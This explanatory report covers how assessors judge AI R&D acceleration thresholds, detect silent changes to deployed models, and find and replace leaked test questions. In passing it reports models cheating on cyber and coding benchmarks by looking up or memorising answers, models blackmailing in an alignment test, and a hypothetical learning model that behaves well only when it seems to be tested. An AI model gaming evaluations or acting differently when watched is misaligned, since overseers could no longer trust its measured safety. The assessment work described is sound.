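A recent dispute shows that a verdict of "below the threshold" can mean little when a model is close to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, covers, among other things, the danger that AI might automate AI research. The company's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reaching it requires the company to observe or expect overall capability to be advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI and not from other inputs, such as more computing power.

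In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the acceleration could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

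METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be true because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a model reaches it before the danger becomes serious.

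The claimed margin between an acceleration factor of 1.97 and 2 was only 0.022 of a doubling, by the lead-time formula. Even if the factor took a year to double, it would reach 2 in about eight days.

The uncertainty was far larger than that margin. In a companion assessment, METR estimated from Anthropic's own capability index that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once recent unreleased models were included. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which is relevant to the policy's second condition, but it is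 very unsure of that figure.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concludes from the public text that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

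With a range this wide, neither "crossed" nor "not crossed" had strong support in August. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and an assessor in the same position should publish the estimate with its range. The decision to prepare should depend on the upper end of the range, because waiting for the central estimate to cross can use up the time needed to prepare. METR's review appeared 113 days after 15 July, the date its verdict applies to. A delay that long would have used up nearly four of the five months of lead time in the earlier example.

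## Checking whether the model in service is still the one that was tested

A provider can change a deployed system without renaming it, so an assessor cannot rely on the name to tell whether an old result still applies. The assessor can look for a public record of the provider's changes, or send the old prompts again and compare the answers.

### Changes under one name

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models that then powered ChatGPT. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions that it should have declined in March, and 5% in June. When the team added a popular jailbreak to the same questions, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 became slightly less careful, answering 2% of the questions without the jailbreak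 in March and 8% in June.

Most readers noticed a different result, an apparent collapse in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers, and took it as proof that the model was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that the paper had not shown a loss of capability. In the version of the paper they read, all 500 test numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite", so neither was working out the answer.

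The current version of the paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy on them still fell from 84% to 51%. Always answering "composite" would score 50% on that set, so the June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reply well. The March figure fits it less well, because always answering "prime" would also score 50%. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March model could spot those. The drop still isn't evidence of a lost capability, because the June model ignored the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March model scored only 60%.

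This does little to reassure a safety tester, because refusal is a behaviour, and a measured refusal rate can go out of date even if the model's knowledge has not changed.

Such changes still happen, sometimes within a week. After finding the 28-point rise in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts, the BioTIER group began running all 542 prompts regularly on models from ten developers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives the first month's results. Between early October and early November, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Claude Opus 5.5 kept refusing about 99% of them, but the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, or about 28 more of the 144. Most other models stayed steady. Detecting the changes in both Gemini and Opus 5.5 required hazardous and harmless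 prompts.

The form of a refusal can indicate what changed. When Marshall and colleagues score a response, they first check whether the API returned a code for a refusal or a content filter. If it didn't, they pass the text to their jury of models. A code points to a classifier outside the model, whereas a written refusal normally comes from the model itself. Gemini's switch from written refusals to coded ones therefore suggests that Google added a classifier or made an existing one stricter. SecureBio also traced the changes in Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to API-level blocks. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement on 9 November that it had continued to reduce false positives in its safety classifiers.

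The type of refusal can't show that the model stayed the same. Once a classifier blocks a request, nobody outside the company sees what the model would have written, so Google could have retrained Gemini at the same time without leaving any sign in the refusals. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the credit assignment problem, in which outsiders can't tell which part of a closed product is responsible for its behaviour. Whether a refusal comes from the classifier or the model matters because a protection that depends on a classifier disappears wherever someone serves the same model without it.

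### What providers disclose

Assessors would need to do less of this checking if providers published every change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how close providers come to doing so. It scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Replicate, that offer models from several developers.

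Abraham and Bucknall settled the scorecard's 29 questions before they began scoring the nine providers. Most are yes-or-no questions worth one point, while numerical ones, such as how many days' notice a provider gives before retiring a model, are worth up to three. One person scored every provider from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. If all nine providers scored zero on a question, the team searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

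The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8). The scores measure what outsiders can verify, so a low score doesn't mean that a provider changes its models more often or deliberately hides anything. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or numbered model names in its API | 9 |
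| Publishes safety figures | 7 |
| Documents a model name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the results describe the model they are using. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can choose "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't state whether OpenAI tested that snapshot.

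Anthropic came closest to fully linking the model it tested to the model in service. It names a fixed snapshot and states that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final version. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Customers must also rely on Anthropic's word that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the snapshot's name match what the company tested.

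An alias makes it even harder to match a test to the model in service. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these releases, but an undated test report on "deepseek-chat" could describe any of them. The model behind a chatbot is harder to identify than the one behind an API, because none of the seven providers that run both discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses.

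The same model can also behave differently depending on who serves it. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also run a model at lower numerical precision to save money, which can alter its answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model. A refusal rate measured through one service may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same day.

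Replicate's commercial service shows that it is technically possible for providers to link a test to the exact model version tested. Replicate identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's files that changes if the files change. Old versions stay available under their codes, so an assessor can include the code in a report and a reader can later request that version. Customers still have to trust that Replicate runs the files it hashed, and a closed provider would also need to cover its system prompt and classifiers.

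A provider's contract may forbid assessors from checking the model themselves. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. Anthropic used such a clause in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. A testing programme should therefore get written permission before it starts regular checks. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing and rules on which changes should oblige a provider to disclose or retest.

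Models with downloadable weights avoid most of these problems. As Michaelov and colleagues point out, anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy and run a known version for as long as they like. They advise researchers to record when and where they downloaded the model and which software and hardware they used, because both can also affect the output. Keeping a copy doesn't ensure that people who use the model through somebody else's service get the same version.

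### Comparing answers from two dates

When a provider offers no such link, an assessor can test statistically whether the service has changed. The test compares the service's current answers with a sample from the original assessment, so the assessor has to collect that sample during that assessment.

Comparing one old answer with one new answer won't work, since a model can answer the same prompt differently twice in a row. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. Applied to a service that may have changed over time, the method works like this:

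1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and settings. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and limited each answer to 50 tokens.
2. Send each prompt about ten times at the time of the assessment, and keep the 250 answers.
3. Send the same prompts again at the later date, with the same settings.
4. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
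5. Calculate the distance between the old and new collections, and check whether it is larger than chance would produce.

The distance compares the similarity of answers within each collection to the similarity between the two:

distance = similarity within old + similarity within new − 2 × similarity between old and new

Suppose two old answers to the same prompt match at 40% of positions on average, and so do two new ones. If the model hasn't changed, an old and a new answer should also match at about 40%, so the distance should be about zero. If they match at only 30%, the distance is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.20.

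To judge whether 0.20 is large, the assessor can pool all 500 answers, divide them at random into two new groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeating this a thousand times shows what distances chance alone produces. If the assessor reports a change only when the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, a single test of an unchanged model has about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

In simulations, this test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included running the model at lower precision and adding a hidden watermark to its text. The test was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision. It detected fine-tuning on code even though all the test prompts were Wikipedia text, so an assessor doesn't have to guess which subject a developer has retrained the model on.

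Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven of the services gave measurably different answers from the reference. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes using the same test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test found several whose answers differed from the official ones, but the paper warns that a pass does not guarantee that a service is faithful. The test covers only the prompts in the sample, and a small change may not show up in 250 answers.

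#### Cheaper tests with a single token

Even a cheap audit becomes expensive if someone repeats it every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by using information that some APIs return alongside the text. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these APIs report the logarithms of the highest few. The method sends a single letter, "x", asks for one token in reply, and records those numbers. They vary a little even when the model stays the same, because the provider's computers handle many requests at once. So the method averages ten readings from before the suspected change and ten from after it:

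*S* = average over tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

The same kind of shuffling then shows whether *S* is larger than chance would produce. To compare methods, the team made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models and measured how well each method distinguished them from the originals. The scores below give the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

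| Method | Score | Cost of sampling hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own paper, partly because many of these alterations are tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning. Log probability tracking can often detect even a change that small, but at one reading an hour, it needs ten hours of readings after the change for a full comparison.

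The team used the method to watch 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per service per year at Fireworks, 1.3 at Azure and 0.8 at Chutes, but no provider confirmed them. The method needs an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them.

A later method, B3IT, needs only the text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. The probability of token *i* depends on its score *z* and on the temperature *T*, a setting that controls how random the output is:

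*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal scores each appear half of the time. If a tiny change to the weights raises one score by 0.02, that token appears 88% of the time, which is easy to notice. If one token had started with a lead of 1, it would appear practically every time both before and after the change, so the outputs would not reveal it.

Such prompts are easy to find. The team sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial services, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. In tests on altered models, B3IT was about as accurate as log probability tracking, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only text. The team also tried B3IT on 131 services.

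#### What neutral prompts miss

These methods send harmless prompts, so they can miss the kind of change that BioTIER detected. A classifier that blocks only questions about dangerous biology will not affect a model's reply to "x" or its continuation of a Wikipedia article, so Gemini's refusal rate could rise by 28 points without these methods detecting it. A programme therefore also needs to repeat a set of safety prompts.

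For these, the assessor can compare outcomes rather than wording. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple statistic for this:

*D* = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes might be answering, refusing, or passing the request to a person. The statistic can show changes that leave the overall rate the same. Suppose a retest of the 400 questions in the January example again gives 280 refusals, or 70%, but the chatbot now answers 40 questions that it used to refuse and refuses 40 that it used to answer. *D* is then 80 ÷ 400, or 20%. The assessor can read those 80 questions to see whether the newly answered ones are more dangerous than the newly refused ones.

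Some of that 20% may be random. When Chen and colleagues gave each snapshot of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, 2.8% of the March snapshot's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June snapshot's. Between the two snapshots, 27% of the answers differed, far more than chance would explain. An assessor should measure the random variation by running the original test twice on the same day.

The statistic also can't detect a change within one type of outcome. A chatbot that used to answer a question vaguely and now gives accurate instructions counts as having answered both times. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the content of the answers as well.

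Any of these methods can miss a change that affects only some users. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A check that sent ten requests at random during that peak would have had about a 17% chance of missing the faults (0.84¹⁰). A monitor on the API can also miss changes to a chatbot. Three times in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and the other on a bad update.

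### From a detected change to a safety finding

An alarm from log probability tracking shows that a service's output probabilities have changed, but not whether the cause was, for example, new graphics processors, a software upgrade or a retrained model. An assessor who treated every alarm as a safety problem would spend much of the budget investigating routine maintenance.

The size of the statistical change is a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of services with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks, and the distance explained only 39% of the variation. In one pair, both services failed nearly every task, but the distance was large because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. The relationship might be even weaker for safety, since a model can change its style completely without becoming more willing to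 help with a weapon.

A model can even appear to have got worse when it has improved. In the 2023 study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the testing software couldn't read. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% in March.

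An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the relevant safety tests, and only their results can show whether the risk has changed. The reruns should include both hazardous and harmless requests, since the provider may have relaxed its safeguards or made them needlessly strict. Until the results are in, the assessor can state only that the old figures may no longer describe the service. The absence of an alarm doesn't confirm the old figures either, because each method can miss a lot.

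### Models that keep learning while in use

All these comparisons assume that a provider changes a model in separate steps and leaves it alone in between. Today's main models mostly work this way, since their weights stay fixed while people use them. Under continual learning, a model would adjust its weights as it talked to users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers how this would affect safety assessments. According to the paper, as of January 2026 continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was still some way off.

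Continual learning changes a model's weights, unlike the memory features that chatbots already have. A chatbot that recalls a user's name looks it up in stored notes. Such notes can still change how a deployed system answers, so a test on a new account may not reflect what a long-standing user sees. But the provider can delete a harmful note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behaviour from the weights. Abbas and colleagues suggest keeping new information in this kind of memory first and moving it into the weights only rarely, after testing for damage to older behaviour.

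The Oxford group illustrates the danger with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which refuses to write malware and passes its assessment. After release, it learns from how users react to its answers. Some users are security professionals with a legitimate need, who object when it refuses and are pleased when it gives in. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns that giving in usually gets a good reaction, and it refuses less often. The refusal rate measured in the assessment is now wrong, even though nobody attacked CodeBot and no developer chose to loosen the safeguard. CodeBot might also learn about attacks from conversations with security researchers, which would make its capability evaluation out of date too.

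More frequent testing would be only a partial solution for a model that learns from every conversation, because the model also learns from the tests and might learn to behave well only when a conversation looks like a test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what the model learns, keeping the parts that encode safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and limiting how far the model may drift before someone has to assess it again. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

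A drift limit would work only if testers measured drift from the version that was assessed. Suppose 1% of a model's outcomes change each week, on different questions each time. Comparing each week's model with the previous week's would always show a 1% change, yet after 20 weeks a fifth of the outcomes would differ from those in the assessment. The developer would therefore have to keep a frozen copy of the assessed version and compare every later version with it. Testers could also work on frozen copies of later versions, which wouldn't change during testing, but users would have a newer version by the time the results arrived.

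## Finding leaked test questions and replacing them

In the January example, GPT-6 Sol's 95% refusal rate on the 400 old questions could reflect either better safeguards or leaked questions. To find out which, an assessor has to look for signs that the questions leaked, and usually has to write new ones as well.

### How questions reach a model

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where testers often publish their questions as downloadable files, so test questions can end up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a trial in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, received one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. The model solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in the file with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example". None of that text was in the prompt.

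A model can also learn answers from pages that never mention the test, such as release notes, forum threads and write-ups. Tests also reuse questions from other tests. According to *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), 45% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench come from older collections, including HarmBench. Training on HarmBench may therefore expose a model to part of JailbreakBench.

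Developers have a good reason to train on safety test prompts, because they can use lists of harmful requests to teach models to refuse. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built between 830 and 1,330 training examples from HarmBench and reported its final results on other test sets. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained on 100 HarmBench prompts and tested on a different 100. Both papers kept training and test prompts separate, but an outsider who later ran all of HarmBench on one of these models would partly be measuring how well it had learned the prompts it was trained on.

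A model with web access can find the answers during the test itself. The US standards agency NIST, whose centre CAISI tests AI models, looked for this in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. It found three cases in which GPT-5 solved an exercise with an answer from the internet, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models it checked. The effect can be larger in other tests. NIST reports that when the company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%.

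Unpublished questions can also leak, because anyone who tests a commercial model through its API sends the questions to the provider, which may keep a copy.

### Why leakage misleads differently in capability and refusal tests

Leaked answers raise a model's score on a capability test. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the assessor will think the model is closer to the danger threshold than it is and may take precautions too early, which wastes resources but is fairly safe.

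In a refusal test, leaked questions cause the opposite error and can make a model look safer than it is. A model that has learned to refuse 400 particular questions may still comply when real users word their requests differently.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on good responses to thousands of dilemmas they had generated to resemble those in a safety test. The test places a model in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. The training reduced the rate of misconduct on the test from 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But this kind of training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits that used other situations.

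Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on related material can also improve behavior more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement on the test from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma, and the model trained on these conversations also did better in the broader audit.

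### Methods for detecting leaks

The most direct way to find leaked test questions is to search the training data for them. Only someone with access to the data can do this, which rules out outsiders for most commercial models. A search for exact text also misses paraphrases. *HARC* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist jailbreaks, reports that a dataset used to train one of its comparison models contained no prompts that exactly matched the test prompts, but did overlap with them in topic.

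Test authors can make the search easier by adding to every file a marker string, a random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can then filter any document that contains it out of the training data, and a model that can recite the string has probably seen one of the files. The string doesn't keep the questions out of the training data if developers don't filter for it, or if somebody quotes the questions without it. A model may also remember the questions but not the string, so a failure to recite it is only weak evidence that the questions didn't leak.

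#### Asking the model to complete hidden text

Outsiders can show a model half of a question and see whether it supplies the rest. A correct completion suggests that the question leaked, but some questions are so formulaic that a model could guess the ending. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoided this problem by leaving the target question out of the prompt. It gave four base models (pre-trained models without post-training) a few solved examples and one test question, let them keep writing after the answer, and compared the output with the rest of the test set. It counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer.

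For ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, 96.3% of HumanEval leaked, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The team then recalculated each model's scores, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

The adjusted score is a lower bound, since a model may be perfectly able to solve a question it has memorised. The published figures also make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on the questions that it did not recite:

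| Benchmark | Leaked | Original score | Adjusted score | Score on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% (six questions) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the remaining questions as on the whole test. Either it could have answered most of the leaked questions without having seen them, or it had seen the remaining ones too but didn't recite them. The completion method can't distinguish these explanations, but a test with new questions could.

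The method can also raise false alarms. On WinoGrande, all four models appeared to leak between 12% and 15% of the questions, but those questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one from the other. Strict matching misses many leaks, too. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with rewritten reference solutions, and ERNIE's measured leakage on it was only 6.1%.

Chat models don't usually continue the text of a test question, so testers have to look for other signs of a leak. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a computer's command line and hidden tests mark the result, one task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The hidden tests check the range of each voice, which the instructions never mention. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges. An automatic judge found hidden rules of this kind in the model's normal work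 on 9 of 63 tasks, and on 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3.

A musically competent model could have guessed conventional vocal ranges, so no single case is conclusive. The paper cites stronger evidence from an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying that rule.

#### Comparing old and new questions

If a model does well on questions written before the end of its training data and badly on later ones, it may have memorised the earlier questions, or the later ones may be harder. The comparison must split the questions at the end of the training data, not at the earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable.

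An assessor can also keep the questions and test an older model. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so the test could not have appeared in their pre-training data. This works only while a suitable old model is still available.

A fresh parallel test set, with new questions on the same topics, is the most useful check for an outsider. Its weakness is that nobody can write a second set of exactly equal difficulty. An older model that predates the published questions can serve as a control:

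effect of familiarity ≈ (old score − fresh score, new model) − (old score − fresh score, control model)

Suppose the official's staff write 100 new biology questions, and GPT-6 Sol refuses 75% of them, compared with 95% of the old ones. Suppose also that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released before the old questions came out, is still available through the API and refuses 70% of the old questions and 66% of the new ones. That 4-point difference seems unrelated to leakage, so familiarity with the old questions would explain about 16 of the 20 points for GPT-6 Sol. With only 100 new questions, this estimate could easily be off by ten points. It also assumes that the change in wording affects both models equally.

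#### Reading the transcripts

None of these methods shows whether a model looked up an answer during the test. The assessor has to check the transcript, the record of what the model did, to find out. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI, with too many transcripts to read by hand, gave language models a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark and had them search for examples. These reviewing models may miss a trick that isn't on the list, and a model that remembers an answer can give it without a search that would appear in the transcript.

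The Decoder reports that in cyber tests by AISI, the British institute, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Those rates include attacks on the test infrastructure and guessed solutions as well as lookups. An assessor can prevent most lookups by cutting off web access, but that also removes a tool that real users have. Blocking only the pages that discuss the test is more realistic but takes constant upkeep.

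### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely used tests of programming ability, and OpenAI tracks progress in this area as part of its Preparedness Framework. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug in a public software project. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

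OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task came from Django, a web programming framework. Its hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the bug report did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the official solution and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific information the answers contained, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

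This shows that the models had seen some tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. A second finding makes a large effect on the highest scores more plausible. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had serious flaws. In many cases, the hidden tests rejected correct repairs or demanded features that the bug report never mentioned. If no model could pass the flawed tasks without having seen them before, a model that had not seen them could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so any further gains would have come increasingly from tasks where memory helps most.

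OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of leakage there, and no model reproduced a complete repair. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A programme that switches to a cleaner test should check the new questions for errors before relying on them.

### Evidence about safety tests is thin

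Leakage is much less well documented in safety benchmarks. The Anthropic experiment is the best evidence that training on test-like scenarios can produce a falsely reassuring score, but it involved deliberate training on similar material, not leaked test questions. Several studies compare old and new safety prompts, but in each one the new prompts also differ in style or difficulty. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the best of ten safety classifiers fell from 91.0% accuracy on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones. However, the intent of the new prompts was better hidden, and Young accepts that contamination is unproven.

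*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) allows a rough use of the control formula. It regenerated the prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests based on government and company policies, and scored 14 models on both sets from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 on the old English prompts to 0.62 on the new ones, possibly in part because the old prompts had leaked. Llama 3 8B also fell, from 0.70 to 0.61, but leaked prompts can't explain its drop of 0.09 because Meta released the model in April 2024, three months before AIR-BENCH 2024 came out.

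The average drop across all 14 models was only 0.06, and subtracting it leaves a drop of 0.10 for Kimi K2. Even that isn't good evidence of leakage, because half of the new prompts open with an appeal to authority, a simple jailbreak that may work better on some models than on others.

### When the answer key becomes wrong

A question can also go out of date without leaking, when the correct answer changes but the answer key isn't updated. A benchmark from 2023 gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a point. Outdated answers lower the scores of well-informed models, whereas leakage raises scores.

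Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how many official answers were out of date in five popular tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change over time, searched the web for current answers in July 2025, and compared these with the official ones. The last column here multiplies their two figures, the share of questions whose answers can change and the share of those with outdated official answers, to give the outdated share of the whole benchmark.

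| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated among those | Outdated in the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |

Some of this apparent ageing is probably error, since human checkers found about 10% of the retrieved answers wrong. The effect on a model's total score is smaller still, because the model loses a point only when it gives the new answer. It was largest for GPT-4o mini on TruthfulQA, where the model gave a current answer that the old key marked wrong for 23% of the time-sensitive questions, or about 4.5% of the whole test. Jiang and colleagues tested mainly small models from 2023 and 2024, so newer models with more recent knowledge might lose more points.

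This can affect safety tests wherever the right answer depends on a law, a policy or a social norm. The tests can also lack questions about risks that nobody had written rules for. When the AIR-BENCH Live software scanned regulations from 2024 to 2026, it added 21 risks, including the theft of model weights, to the existing 314.

An outdated answer key is much easier to repair than a leaked test. The assessor can date the key, recheck only the time-sensitive questions before each round, and rescore the saved answers from earlier rounds without rerunning the old models.

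### Replacing the questions

For leaked questions, there are four main remedies, and each makes results either harder to compare or harder for outsiders to check.

| Remedy | Cost in comparability | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | None while the questions stay the same | Outsiders can't inspect the questions |
| Rotating hidden subset | Rounds share fewer questions the further apart they are | Outsiders can inspect only retired questions |
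| Dated questions | Every edition is a different test | Small, because each edition can be public after use |
| Questions generated on demand | Difficulty and style can vary between rounds | Small, but developers can train on the output of a public generator |

Keeping a test private protects it from leakage but not from saturation, and it also makes the test's errors harder to find. Outside engineers could find the flaws in SWE-benchVerified because the tasks were public. A private test therefore needs independent reviewers with access to the questions. For published tests, OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files and having developers strictly filter their training data for marker strings.

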